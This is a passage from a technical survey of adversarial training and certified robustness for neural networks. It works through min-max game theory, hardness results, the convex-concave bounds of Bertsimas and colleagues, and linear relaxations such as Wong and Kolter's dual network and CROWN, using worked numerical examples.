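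Exact ties are rare for arbitrary parameters, but minimizing a maximum tends to produce them, since the largest loss falls until it meets another one. Even a near-tie can make a step of ordinary size raise the robust loss. If the loss at δ = 1 in the example starts at 1.03 instead of 1, the step against its gradient is a descent direction, but the robust loss starts to rise once the step size exceeds 0.005, and a step of 0.1 raises it to 1.1.

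The consequences would be mild if L were convex in θ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states Danskin's theorem for this case. The gradient at any single maximizer is then a subgradient of φ, which is the slope of an affine function that touches φ at θ and is nowhere above it. Steps against subgradients may raise φ temporarily, but they converge to its minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably. A network's loss is not convex in θ, so this argument does not apply.

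In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, the corrected direction made robustness increase faster early in training for networks with smooth activations. Ordinary adversarial training still performed better on ReLU networks with batch normalization, which rescales the activations within each batch. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this result.

### The order of play

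In robust training the attacker moves second and can tailor δ to the parameters. If the attacker had to move first, the trainer could respond to a known perturbation, and the resulting loss could only be lower or equal:

max over δ of min over θ of L ≤ min over θ of max over δ of L.

The two sides are equal if L is convex in θ and concave in δ and both sets are convex and compact. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple example where they differ, with loss (θ − δ)² and both variables between 0 and 1. If the attacker moves second, the trainer's best choice is θ = ½, and the worst-case loss is ¼. If the trainer moves second, it can choose θ = δ, and the loss is zero. No pair of choices is stable, because the trainer can lower the loss by moving θ to δ whenever they differ, and the attacker can raise it by moving δ away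 when they are equal.

Taking turns can therefore fail even if each player finds an exact best response. From θ = 0, the attacker chooses δ = 1, the trainer responds with θ = 1, the attacker moves to δ = 0, and the cycle repeats. The worst-case loss is 1 at every parameter the trainer visits, four times the optimum. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best responses may not converge for a linear classifier, even in a model with a unique equilibrium that is robust.

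Because finding global solutions is infeasible for general losses, much of the theory studies local ones. The weakest common concept is a stationary pair, where neither player can improve the loss to first order by a small permitted move. For (θ − δ)², the stationary pairs are exactly those with θ = δ. One of these pairs has θ = 0, which gives the largest possible worst-case loss. In every stationary pair, the perturbation is the least harmful one available.

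In 2020 Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan proposed a local solution concept that respects the order of play, so the attacker may respond to a small change in θ with a small change in δ. This concept still excludes the example's solution, θ = ½, because at δ = 1 moving θ slightly towards 1 lowers the loss, whatever small change the attacker makes in response. θ = ½ is optimal because the attacker can jump to δ = 0, and no local concept takes that jump into account.

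### Randomized classifiers and attackers

The two orders of play can again give the same value if the players choose probability distributions instead of single points. In the example, suppose the attacker moves first and picks δ = 0 or δ = 1 with equal probability. The expected loss is θ²/2 + (1 − θ)²/2. Its minimum is ¼, at θ = ½, the same value as when the attacker moves second. Only the attacker needs to randomize here because the loss is convex in θ.

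If the loss is not convex in θ, the classifier may also have to be random for the order of play not to matter. Suppose only the perturbation +ε fools network A and only −ε fools network B. Against a single network, the attacker always succeeds when moving second and always fails when moving first. If the trainer and the attacker both choose at random, the attack succeeds half the time in either order, provided the attacker does not know which network was drawn.

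When the classifier and the attacker can both randomize, the expected loss is linear in each player's distribution, and a mixture of two distributions is again a distribution. The game over distributions therefore has the convex-concave form that the original game lacks. Laurent Meunier and colleagues proved in 2021 that this randomized game has no duality gap. Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed proved a minimax theorem for losses such as the logistic loss in binary classification, where the classifier can be any measurable function of the input.

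These theorems do not provide a way to train a single network. An optimal strategy may be a distribution over many parameter vectors, and averaging those vectors does not help because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. Deploying one network drawn from that distribution brings back the original problem, since an attacker who can examine it moves second again. A theorem about all measurable functions also does not identify the parameters of any network.

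The computation is also no easier. Even if each of 784 pixels has only ten permitted values, the attacker's distribution covers 10^784 perturbations. An algorithm can avoid listing them all by adding one best response at a time, but finding each one requires another non-concave maximization.

### The complexity of finding stationary pairs

Stationary pairs are a weak goal, but finding them is still hard in general. When minimizing a smooth non-convex function, projected gradient descent finds a point that is stationary to within a tolerance τ in a number of steps proportional to 1/τ², because each step lowers the function value. But descent in θ combined with ascent in δ has no comparable quantity that decreases at every step, and it can cycle.

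Most of the hardness results use the complexity class PPAD, which contains search problems that always have a solution because of a parity argument. The typical problem gives one end of a path in an exponentially large graph and asks for another end, which must exist. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also in this class, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for its hardest problems. The results cover the following min-max problems with smooth objectives:

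- *Joint constraints.* Daskalakis and colleagues show that deciding whether an approximate global solution exists is NP-hard. Approximate local solutions always exist if the neighbourhood is small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete when the permitted values of δ may depend on θ. Any algorithm that only evaluates the function and its gradient can need exponentially many evaluations.
- *Different constraints for the two players.* *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem is then PPAD-hard even if the objective is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's variables separately.
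- *Independent constraints.* Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove PPAD-hardness when each player chooses freely from a box.
- *Independent constraints with a limited number of evaluations.* Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, prove an exponential lower bound on function and gradient evaluations. It depends on no complexity assumption and allows unlimited computation between evaluations.
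- *Quadratic objectives.* Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, extend PPAD-hardness to quadratic polynomials on a box, even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms.
- *One variable per player.* Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, show that a deterministic algorithm can need on the order of 1/√τ evaluations. They also prove hardness for CLS, a subclass of PPAD. Unless every problem in CLS is easy, no algorithm has a running time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy.

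Until 2026, these results did not cover problems with the form of adversarial training, where U is the same for every θ. Under joint constraints, where the allowed δ depends on θ, the lower bound of Daskalakis and colleagues holds even for objectives that are concave in δ, but such problems need only polynomially many evaluations when the constraints are independent.

The hardness proofs use the objective F(θ)·(θ − δ), where θ and δ have the same dimension and F maps vectors to vectors. If the constraints keep δ close to θ, a stationary pair gives a vector z that approximately satisfies F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every permitted z′. Finding such a z is PPAD-hard for suitable F, so finding a stationary pair is too.

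Bernasconi and Castiglioni could not use the constraint that keeps θ and δ close. In their construction, the distances between blocks of θ and δ encode the truth values in a Boolean circuit. If every gate works correctly, a stationary pair solves a PPAD-hard circuit problem. If some gate fails, the corresponding blocks are close together and solve the problem for F.

The hardness of the problem with independent constraints therefore comes from non-concavity in δ. But these worst-case results concern specially constructed smooth functions, not the losses of trained ReLU networks. Adversarial training can also lower the robust loss without reaching a stationary pair. Solving the inner maximization exactly would reduce training to ordinary non-convex minimization of φ, but that maximization is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

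### Guarantees for two-layer networks

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, summarizes two earlier positive results for networks with one hidden layer, both under strong assumptions. Gao and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2020) show that adversarial training of sufficiently wide networks reaches a small robust training loss, measured against the attack used in training. Neither group analyses whether that attack finds the worst perturbation. Gao and colleagues assume smooth activations and a width exponential in the input dimension, while Zhang and colleagues cover ReLU networks of polynomial width.

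Mianjy and Arora analyse the attack as well, for any width. They use the leaky ReLU, max(αz, z), whose small positive slope α for negative inputs avoids flat regions. They fix the output weights at random values and train only the hidden layer. During the attack, they replace the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, with −log(1 + exp(m)). Both losses rise as the margin falls, so the worst perturbation is the same, but the replacement is concave in the margin and is steeper when the margin is large.

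Their training theorem also assumes bounded data that a linear classifier can separate with a margin γ larger than the radius ε. The number of training steps is then proportional to 1/((γ − ε)²τ²), where τ is the target error. They acknowledge that such data do not require a nonlinear network.

The guarantee covers only errors in which the attack pushes the margin below −β. With the weights scaled so that the margin changes by at most ε within the ball, β must be at least 2ε(1 − α). The perturbed margin can then fall below −β only if the unperturbed margin is below −ε(1 − 2α), which is negative if α is less than ½. For typical leaky ReLUs, with slopes of 0.2 or less, the guarantee therefore covers only points that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. With α = 1, the lower bound on β is zero and the guarantee covers every successful attack, but the network is then linear and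 the dual-norm formula already gives its worst perturbation.

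## Bounds from splitting each layer into convex and concave parts

Adversarial training reduces the loss at the perturbations a local search finds. Bertsimas and colleagues instead train on upper estimates of the worst-case loss. Their lemma bounds this loss by replacing each score difference with its largest value mₖ, and they then replace each mₖ with an estimate that is easy to compute. One estimate linearizes the network and is only approximately an upper bound. The other is a provable upper bound, obtained by splitting the weights of each layer by sign and using a different conjugate for each part. Both are explicit formulas in θ, so gradient descent can minimize the resulting loss without extra variables. Other methods, including the one in *Certified Training* (2022), also put upper bounds on score differences into the cross-entropy loss but compute those bounds differently.

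### First-order penalties

The simplest first-order method replaces the loss with its tangent at δ = 0. By the dual-norm formula, the largest value of the tangent over the ball is

L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖∗,

so training becomes ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient.

The tangent can fall far below the worst-case loss even for a linear classifier. Suppose there are two classes, the score difference is −1, its gradient has a dual norm of 3, and the radius is 1. The worst score difference is then 2, which gives a cross-entropy of 2.127. The penalized loss is only 1.120, because cross-entropy curves upward, away from its tangent. The penalty is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong class, so it nearly vanishes at points classified confidently and correctly.

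Bertsimas and colleagues linearize the score differences and leave the loss itself alone. Their approximate bound for cross-entropy is

log(1 + Σₖ exp(dₖ(0) + ε‖∇dₖ(0)‖∗)),

which needs one gradient for each wrong class. In the linear example it gives 2.127, the exact value. For a ReLU network, the linearized score differences are exact if no neuron switches anywhere in U, and the formula is then a true upper bound on the loss. Under the same condition, the penalized loss is never above the true worst case, since cross-entropy is convex in δ there and a convex function is nowhere below its tangent.

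The difference was large in their experiments, which used a network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons each. On MNIST, under attacks with a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, accuracy was 84.7 percent with the penalized loss and 97.0 percent with either the approximate bound or adversarial training. On Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the penalized loss gave 56.8 percent, slightly less than the 58.3 percent from ordinary training. The approximate bound gave 79.8 percent and adversarial training 80.4 percent.

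### How often the approximate bound holds

If a neuron switches inside U, the linearized score difference can be too high or too low. In the two-neuron example with radius 1, the estimated maximum is 0 for a data point slightly left of zero and about 2 for one slightly right of it, where the slope is 2. The true maximum is 1 in both cases.

Bertsimas and colleagues measured how often the approximate bound exceeded the loss found by projected gradient ascent. They trained networks on 46 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data, and checked every 500 training steps. For the maximum norm, the bound was higher in 99 percent of checks at radii from 0.0008 to 0.01, in 95 percent at 0.1, and in 79 percent at 1. For the sum norm, the bound was still higher in 98 percent of checks at radius 1, but with many inputs, a sum-norm ball is much smaller than a maximum-norm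 ball of the same radius.

These percentages overstate how often the formula is a true upper bound, because the attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The lemma of Bertsimas and colleagues maximizes each score difference separately, and they suggest that the resulting slack compensates for the linearization error. That can happen only with three or more classes, since the lemma is an equality for two classes.

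### The provable bound for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, a score difference has the form

d(δ) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ·max(0, zᵢ(δ)) − Σⱼ cⱼ·max(0, zⱼ(δ)),

where zᵢ(δ) is the input to hidden neuron i and is affine in δ. The first sum covers the neurons with positive output weights aᵢ, and the second covers those with negative output weights −cⱼ. Bertsimas and colleagues make this function affine in δ and then maximize it:

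1. *Positive weights.* As with convex losses, the convex conjugate turns a·max(0, z) into the maximum of the lines s·a·z with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, and the inner problem becomes a joint maximization over δ and s.
2. *Negative weights.* For fixed s, the remaining function is concave in δ. Its concave conjugate shows that −c·max(0, z) is the minimum of the lines −t·c·z with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1. By Fenchel's theorem, this minimum can move outside the maximum over δ.
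3. *The uncertainty set.* For fixed s and t, the function is affine in δ, and the dual-norm formula gives its maximum.

Let ℓ(s, t) be the value of this affine function at δ = 0 and v(s, t) its slope. Then

max { d(δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = max over s of min over t of { ℓ(s, t) + ε‖v(s, t)‖∗ }.

So far there is no gap for any norm. In the two-neuron example, the affine function is 2sδ − 3t(δ − ½), and for radius 1 the expression in braces is 3t/2 + |2s − 3t|. For a given s, this is smallest at t = 2s/3, where it equals s. The maximum over s is therefore 1, which is the true maximum of g.

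The approximate bound leaves out the formula's optimization over s and t. Setting each s and t to 1 if its neuron is active at the unperturbed input, and to 0 otherwise, gives exactly the linearized score difference. A poor choice of t can only make the result too high, because the formula minimizes over t, but a poor choice of s can make it too low.

### The cost of the exchange

The maximum over s still makes training difficult. It requires the same search over on/off combinations that Toland–Singer duality leaves, and any single s gives a lower bound if the minimum over t is exact. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore swap the maximum and the minimum. As with the order of play in adversarial training, the swap can raise the value but cannot lower it. It would leave the value unchanged if the expression were concave in s and convex in t. The expression is convex in t, but the dual norm makes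 it convex in s as well.

In the example, the maximum over s for a given t is at s = 0 or s = 1, so the bound is the larger of 9t/2 and 3t/2 + |2 − 3t|. The bound equals 2 at t = 0, 1.5 at t = 1/3 and 3 at t = 2/3. The best multiplier is t = 1/3, so the exchange raises the bound from 1 to 1.5.

Adding t to the variables of the training problem would bring back the extra variables for each data point. Bertsimas and colleagues instead set t to 1 for neurons that are active at the unperturbed input and to 0 for the others. The second neuron of the example is inactive at δ = 0, so their rule sets t = 0 and gives a bound of 2, twice the true maximum.

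The default multiplier adds no error as long as no neuron with a negative output weight switches inside U. In the example, this holds up to ε = ½, and the bound is exact. For larger radii, the true maximum stays at 1, while the bound is ε + ½ with the best multiplier and 2ε with the default.

### Why the last step needs the sum norm

For a fixed t, the provable bound has a simple geometric meaning. Each max(0, z) with a negative weight gives way to the line t·z, which is nowhere above it, so the new function is nowhere below d. Only affine terms and ReLUs with positive weights remain, and the new function is convex. At t = 1/3 the example becomes

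2·max(0, δ) − δ + ½,

which is V-shaped and equals 1.5 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1.

The bound is the maximum of this convex function over U. Evaluating the function at the 2d vertices of the sum-norm ball gives the maximum over s and δ together. The same step works algebraically because the dual of the sum norm is the maximum norm, which is the largest of 2d linear functions. Each linear function corresponds to one vertex, and the best s at a vertex switches each ReLU on or off.

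For the maximum norm, computing the bound is NP-hard. If a network has no negative output weights, there is no t to choose and the bound is exact, so computing it on a box would solve maximum cut.

A sum-norm certificate also covers smaller balls in other norms. In d dimensions, a maximum-norm ball of radius r lies inside the sum-norm ball of radius d·r. For images of 784 pixels, certifying a maximum-norm radius of 0.1 this way therefore takes a sum-norm radius of 78.4. The largest sum-norm radius in the certificate results on such images is 28, which covers a maximum-norm radius of only 0.036.

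Even 2d evaluations require a lot of computation for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so it needs 6,144 evaluations, and a training batch of 32 images needs almost 197,000.

### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the method computes an upper bound P on each neuron's input z and an upper bound Q on −z at each vertex. These bounds are exact in the first layer. For P in each later layer, a positive weight multiplies max(0, P) from the layer before, and the absolute value of a negative weight multiplies t·Q from the layer before. The t·Q term is valid because −max(0, z) ≤ −t·z ≤ t·Q. Q is computed in the same way with the signs of the weights reversed.

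All the P and Q are convex functions of δ because the recursion uses only non-negative multipliers, sums and ReLUs. The sign rule for input-convex networks works for the same reason. The final bound is therefore a convex function that is never below the score difference, so its largest value at the vertices of the sum-norm ball bounds the score difference over the whole ball.

Bertsimas and colleagues derive this bound differently, through a lemma that is not true as they state it. The lemma says that for a concave function f and any map z defined on U,

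max { f(z(δ)) : δ ∈ U } = min over v of { max { v·z(δ) : δ ∈ U } − f∗(v) }.

Their proof applies Fenchel's theorem to the set of all values z(δ), but the theorem requires that set to be convex. The set is convex if z is affine and U is convex, as with one hidden layer.

For a counterexample, let z(δ) trace the upper half of the unit circle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and let f(a) = −‖a‖² with the Euclidean norm. Every point on the half-circle has length 1, so the left side is −1. The right side equals the maximum of f over the convex hull of the half-circle. This hull includes the centre of the circle, so the right side is 0, attained at v = 0. The right side can never be below the left, so the lemma still gives an upper bound.

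In their appendix on deeper networks, Bertsimas and colleagues apply the lemma to the inputs of the last hidden layer, which are not affine in δ. They again state an equality, and a small ReLU network shows that it can fail. Let δ range from −1 to 1, and let the second hidden layer have two neurons with inputs

a₁ = max(0, δ),  a₂ = 1 − 2·max(0, −δ).

The network's output is max(0, a₁) − max(0, a₂), whose maximum is 0, reached for example at δ = 1. The formula gives the maximum over s of the minimum over t of max(s − t, t), which is ½. The inputs (a₁, a₂) are (0, −1) at δ = −1 and (1, 1) at δ = 1. Their average, (½, 0), would give an output of ½, but no perturbation produces it.

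The error does not affect the final bound, because the proof uses each step only as an inequality. But it means that with two or more hidden layers, the exchange is not the only source of the gap. In this network, the best t after the exchange still gives ½, and the default gives 1. Bertsimas and colleagues leave open how the tightness of their bound changes from layer to layer.

### Certified accuracy

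Bertsimas and colleagues used the provable bound to certify networks from several training methods. Each network had three hidden layers of 200 neurons. The table gives the percentage of test images certified at two of the larger radii they tried, the smallest and the largest.

| Images | Sum-norm radius | Provable bound | Approximate bound, sum norm | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
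| MNIST | 2.8 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| MNIST | 28 | 75.0 | 26.1 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Fashion MNIST | 2.8 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 28 | 67.0 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 45.7 | 43.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.43 | 23.3 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Training on the provable bound gives by far the most certificates at large radii. This is partly because it adjusts the network to make that particular bound small, whereas the adversarially trained networks saw only maximum-norm attacks. A low figure does not show that a network is vulnerable. On Fashion MNIST at radius 28, adversarial training reached 73.2 percent accuracy under sum-norm attacks but only 15.6 percent certified accuracy, and the truth may lie anywhere between. For the provable bound, the two figures were 75.7 and 67.0 percent. (The attack and certificate results may come from different networks,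 because Bertsimas and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each.)

The unit of the radius is also uncertain. Bertsimas and colleagues either scaled pixels to lie between 0 and 1 or standardized them, whichever gave better robustness. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale, so if the radius of 28 refers to standardized inputs, it is less than 9 on that scale.

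The certificate results also omit Wong and Kolter's layerwise relaxation, which appears only in the comparison under attack, so they do not show which of the two provable methods certifies more images. On CIFAR-10, all the networks were weak even on unperturbed images, where no method exceeded 55 percent accuracy.

### Speed and accuracy under attack

The cost of the 2d evaluations shows in the training speeds, given here as average batches per second:

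| Training method | 46 UCI datasets | Three image datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 713 | 473 |
| Penalized loss | 465 | 344 |
| Approximate bound, maximum norm | 18.8 | 56.4 |
| Provable bound | 65.1 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The provable bound was more than three times as fast as the approximate one on tabular data with few inputs, but less than a tenth as fast on images, where it needed too much memory to parallelize fully. For the same reason, Bertsimas and colleagues did not run it on convolutional networks, although they show how to extend the derivation to them.

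The provable bound did worse than adversarial training under moderate attacks on images. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, its accuracy was 86.1 percent on MNIST and 65.1 percent on Fashion MNIST, compared with 97.0 and 80.4 percent for adversarial training. Part of this gap arises because these attacks were limited in the maximum norm, while the provable bound protects against sum-norm perturbations. Under sum-norm attacks of radius 8.4 on Fashion MNIST, the two methods were nearly equal, at 84.2 and 84.6 percent.

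At large radii the order often reversed, and Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that the provable bound has an advantage for larger uncertainty sets. Their attack results are weak evidence for this. With pixels between 0 and 1, an attack with a maximum-norm radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns that grey image to one class, so only images of this class can be classified correctly under the worst attack. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10 percent. The reported accuracies on MNIST at this radius were 86.8 percent for adversarial training and 67.2 percent for the provable bound.

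Standardized inputs could explain those two figures, because standardized MNIST pixels span about 3.2 units, so turning any image uniformly grey requires a radius of about 1.6. But the experiments also include a maximum-norm radius of 5 and a Euclidean radius of 56, which are both large enough to reach the grey image under either scaling. The provable bound's reported accuracy on Fashion MNIST was still 37.8 percent at the maximum-norm radius and 49.4 percent at the Euclidean radius. The attacks, which were projected gradient and fast gradient methods with default settings, must have missed harmful perturbations, so the high accuracies don't show that the networks are robust.

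The UCI results have a similar problem. On average over the 46 datasets, the approximate bound and adversarial training ranked best for radii below 0.1, and the provable bound ranked best for the largest radii. Under Euclidean attacks of radius 10, the provable bound had lower accuracy than adversarial training on only three datasets and improved on it by more than 15 percent on eight. But each feature has a standard deviation of 1 after scaling, so two randomly chosen data points with fewer than 50 features are typically less than 10 apart. An attack of this radius could often turn one data point into another from a different class. No attack can change the output of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, so such a classifier could rank well on datasets with unequal classes.

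### A test on medical images

The results at small radii have some independent support. Lundqvist (2023), in *A Robust Optimization Approach against Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, compared the approximate bound with adversarial training on retinal photographs, images of moles and chest X-rays. He used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and repeated each experiment on ten splits of the data. He trained the networks with a maximum-norm radius of 0.001 and tested them against attacks of up to 0.005, about 1.3 steps on the usual 255-step pixel scale.

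Adversarial training was slightly more accurate under attack on the retinal images and X-rays. On the mole images, the approximate bound was more accurate against the largest attacks, staying above 60 percent when adversarial training had fallen below 50 percent. Adversarial training with ten attack steps took about 40 to 70 percent longer. But the approximate bound had the lowest accuracy on unperturbed images, and its results varied more between splits. It also failed to converge unless training began with three epochs at a tenth of the intended radius. Lundqvist had the same problem with adversarial training on some splits.

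The choice of norm mattered more than the choice between these two methods. The correct penalty against maximum-norm attacks is the sum norm of the gradient. Penalizing the maximum norm of the gradient instead left networks about as vulnerable as ordinary training did, or more so. Lundqvist did not test the full provable bound, because the number of computations grows with the input dimension. He made a preliminary attempt to apply it to only the last layers, but it performed poorly and he did not investigate it further.

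## Linear relaxations of the network and their duals

The last step of the provable layerwise bound of Bertsimas and colleagues is to maximize a convex function, which is practical only over a sum-norm ball. Relaxations avoid this step. A relaxation enlarges the feasible set to make the problem easier to solve, so its maximum is an upper bound on the original maximum. For a ReLU network, the usual relaxation treats each hidden neuron's output as an extra variable and allows any input-output pair in a small convex region around the ReLU's graph. The relaxed problem is convex and has no duality gap, so all the error comes from enlarging the feasible set.

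### Interval bounds

The crudest relaxation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In the first layer, the dual-norm formula gives the exact bounds w·x + b ± ε‖w‖∗ on a neuron's input w·(x + δ) + b. If a neuron's input lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The upper bound on an input in the next layer uses the upper bound of every output with a positive weight and the lower bound of every output with a negative weight.

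In the two-neuron example with δ in [−1, 1], the first neuron's input lies in [−1, 1] and the second's in [−3/2, ½]. Their outputs therefore lie in [0, 1] and [0, ½], which gives an upper bound on g of 2·1 − 3·0 = 2, twice the true maximum. The bound is loose because it combines a first output of 1, which requires δ = 1, with a second output of 0, which requires δ ≤ ½.

### The triangle relaxation

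A tighter relaxation keeps the link between a neuron's input and its output. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU's graph over this interval consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains both segments is the triangle with these three corners. An input z and an output a lie in the triangle when

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Rüdiger Ehlers used this region in 2017 as one step of an exact solver, and Wong and Kolter based a training method on it. A neuron is unstable if its limits l and u have opposite signs. For a stable neuron, the region shrinks to a line segment and causes no error. For an unstable one, the upper line exceeds the ReLU most at z = 0, by −ul/(u − l), so neurons with wide intervals around zero cause the largest errors.

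In the example, the first neuron has a positive weight, so the worst case uses its upper line, (δ + 1)/2. The second has a negative weight, so the worst case uses the lower edges of its triangle, which are the ReLU itself. The relaxed problem is to maximize

δ + 1 − 3·max(0, δ − ½),

which gives 1.5 at δ = ½. The relaxation is tighter than the interval bound but still above the true maximum of 1.

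Suppose the full score difference is g(δ) − 1.2. The worst perturbation gives −0.2, so the prediction is safe, but the triangle relaxation only gives an upper bound of 0.3, so it cannot certify the prediction. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls such methods sound but incomplete because they never certify an unsafe prediction but may fail to certify a safe one.

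The value 1.5 is also the best layerwise conjugate bound for this example. The conjugate bound keeps the first ReLU and maximizes a convex function, whose maximum is at an end of the interval. The relaxation replaces that ReLU with a line that meets it at both ends, so the two maxima agree.

With more inputs, the relaxation can be looser. For one hidden layer and the best multipliers, the conjugate bound never exceeds the triangle bound, because each upper line lies on or above its ReLU. But replacing the positively weighted ReLUs with their upper lines leaves only affine functions once the multipliers are fixed, and the dual-norm formula gives the maximum of an affine function over any norm ball. On a maximum-norm ball, the relaxation therefore replaces an NP-hard computation with a linear program.

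The limits l and u also prevent distant kinks from affecting the bound. At radius ¼, the second neuron is inactive for every allowed perturbation, and the relaxation gives the exact maximum, ½, whereas the Fenchel dual over the whole line gave 1. At radius 1, the Fenchel bound is exact and the relaxation's is looser, but the Fenchel bound requires the conjugate of the whole network.

### Limits for deeper layers

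The triangle for each unstable neuron depends on l and u. Interval arithmetic gives these bounds with little computation. To get tighter bounds, another method goes layer by layer and solves two relaxed problems for each neuron, one for its largest input and one for its smallest, using the triangles of all earlier layers.

Errors accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron in a second hidden layer computes max(0, g(δ) − 1.2). Since g ranges from 0 to 1, this neuron is never active. But the triangle relaxation only bounds g between −0.75 and 1.5, so the neuron's input appears to range from −1.95 to 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives an even wider range, from −2.7 to 0.8. With the triangle relaxation, the neuron is therefore treated as unstable and needs its own triangle, which loosens the bounds on every later layer.

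Solving two linear programs per neuron is impractical for large networks. Wong and Kolter therefore use the dual of each linear program to bound it without a solver.

### The dual network

Write the relaxed problem with zᵢ for the inputs to the neurons of layer i and aᵢ for their outputs. The objective is c·z_K, where z_K is the vector of scores and c has the entry 1 for the wrong class, −1 for the true class, and 0 elsewhere. The constraints are zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, with a₀ = x + δ, and each hidden neuron's input and output must lie in its triangle. A vector of multipliers vᵢ for each equation gives the Lagrangian

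c·z_K + Σᵢ vᵢ·(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ − zᵢ).

Nothing else restricts z_K, so the bound is finite only if v_K = c. The rest splits into separate maxima:

- *The input* contributes (W₁ᵀv₁)·x + ε‖W₁ᵀv₁‖∗, by the dual-norm formula.
- *The biases* contribute Σᵢ vᵢ·bᵢ.
- *Each hidden neuron* contributes the largest value of p·a − v·z over its triangle. Here v is the neuron's own multiplier, and p is its entry in Wᵢ₊₁ᵀvᵢ₊₁, which depends only on the multipliers of the next layer.

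A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so an unstable neuron contributes

max { 0, −v·l, (p − v)·u }.

By weak duality, the sum of these terms bounds the score difference from above for every choice of multipliers. Wong and Kolter choose good multipliers with little computation, in a single pass from the last layer to the first. When the pass reaches a neuron, p is already known. If p is positive, they set v = p·u/(u − l), which makes the second and third entries of the maximum equal and the neuron's contribution as small as possible. If p is negative, the contribution is zero for any v = αp with α between 0 and 1. For stable neurons, v = p if the neuron is always active and v = 0 if it is never active.

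This pass alternates multiplication by a transposed weight matrix with a simple piecewise linear function, so it has the form of a neural network, and Wong and Kolter call it the dual network. It closely resembles backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients. If every neuron is stable, the multipliers equal the gradients of the score difference, and the dual-norm formula gives the bound.

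In effect, the pass replaces a ReLU with the upper edge of its triangle when increasing the neuron's output would raise the objective, and with the line αz when increasing it would lower the objective. The result is an affine function of δ that is never below the score difference on U.

In the two-neuron example, the first neuron has p = 2, v = 1 and a contribution of 1. The second has p = −3, v = −3α and a contribution of zero. Its bias of −½ adds 1.5α, and the input adds |1 − 3α|. The bound is therefore

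1 + 1.5α + |1 − 3α|.

### Choosing the lower slopes

Several well-known methods differ mainly in how they choose α. Wong and Kolter give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, α = u/(u − l). The backward pass is then linear, so they can bound all the neurons of a layer together by replacing c with each unit vector and its negative. Fast-Lin, published at about the same time, uses the same slopes.

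*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the lines separately for each neuron and contains Fast-Lin as a special case. For a ReLU, the slope α that minimizes the area between the line αz and the graph is 1 if u > |l| and 0 if u < |l|. DeepPoly also uses slopes of 0 or 1.

A later version, α-CROWN, treats the slopes as variables. After each backward pass, it takes a gradient step to tighten the bound and clips every slope to the range from 0 to 1. Every slope in this range gives a valid bound, so the procedure can stop at any time. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) states that each step requires one full backward pass and describes DeepPoly as the case with no gradient steps. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses this kind of gradient-based tightening inside a branching search,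 which has to bound many subproblems quickly.

For the two-neuron example over the interval from −1 to 1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Slope α for the second neuron | Bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | none | 2 |
| Slope with the smallest area | 0 | 2 |
| Same slope as the upper line | ¼ | 1.625 |
| Optimized slope | ⅓ | 1.5 |
| Triangle relaxation, solved exactly | none | 1.5 |
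| True maximum | none | 1 |

The smallest-area slope gives a worse bound here than the common slope, although CROWN and DeepPoly usually certify more than Fast-Lin. A line that fits one neuron well is not always the best line for the network, because the network's bound also depends on how the neurons' errors combine.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, leave all the multipliers free instead of computing them from slopes. The bound is then a maximum of linear functions of the multipliers, so it is convex in them, and a subgradient method can minimize it. The bound is not convex in the slopes, because it multiplies the slopes of successive layers together. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter's backward pass makes the bound easy to train on but turns verification into a non-convex problem.

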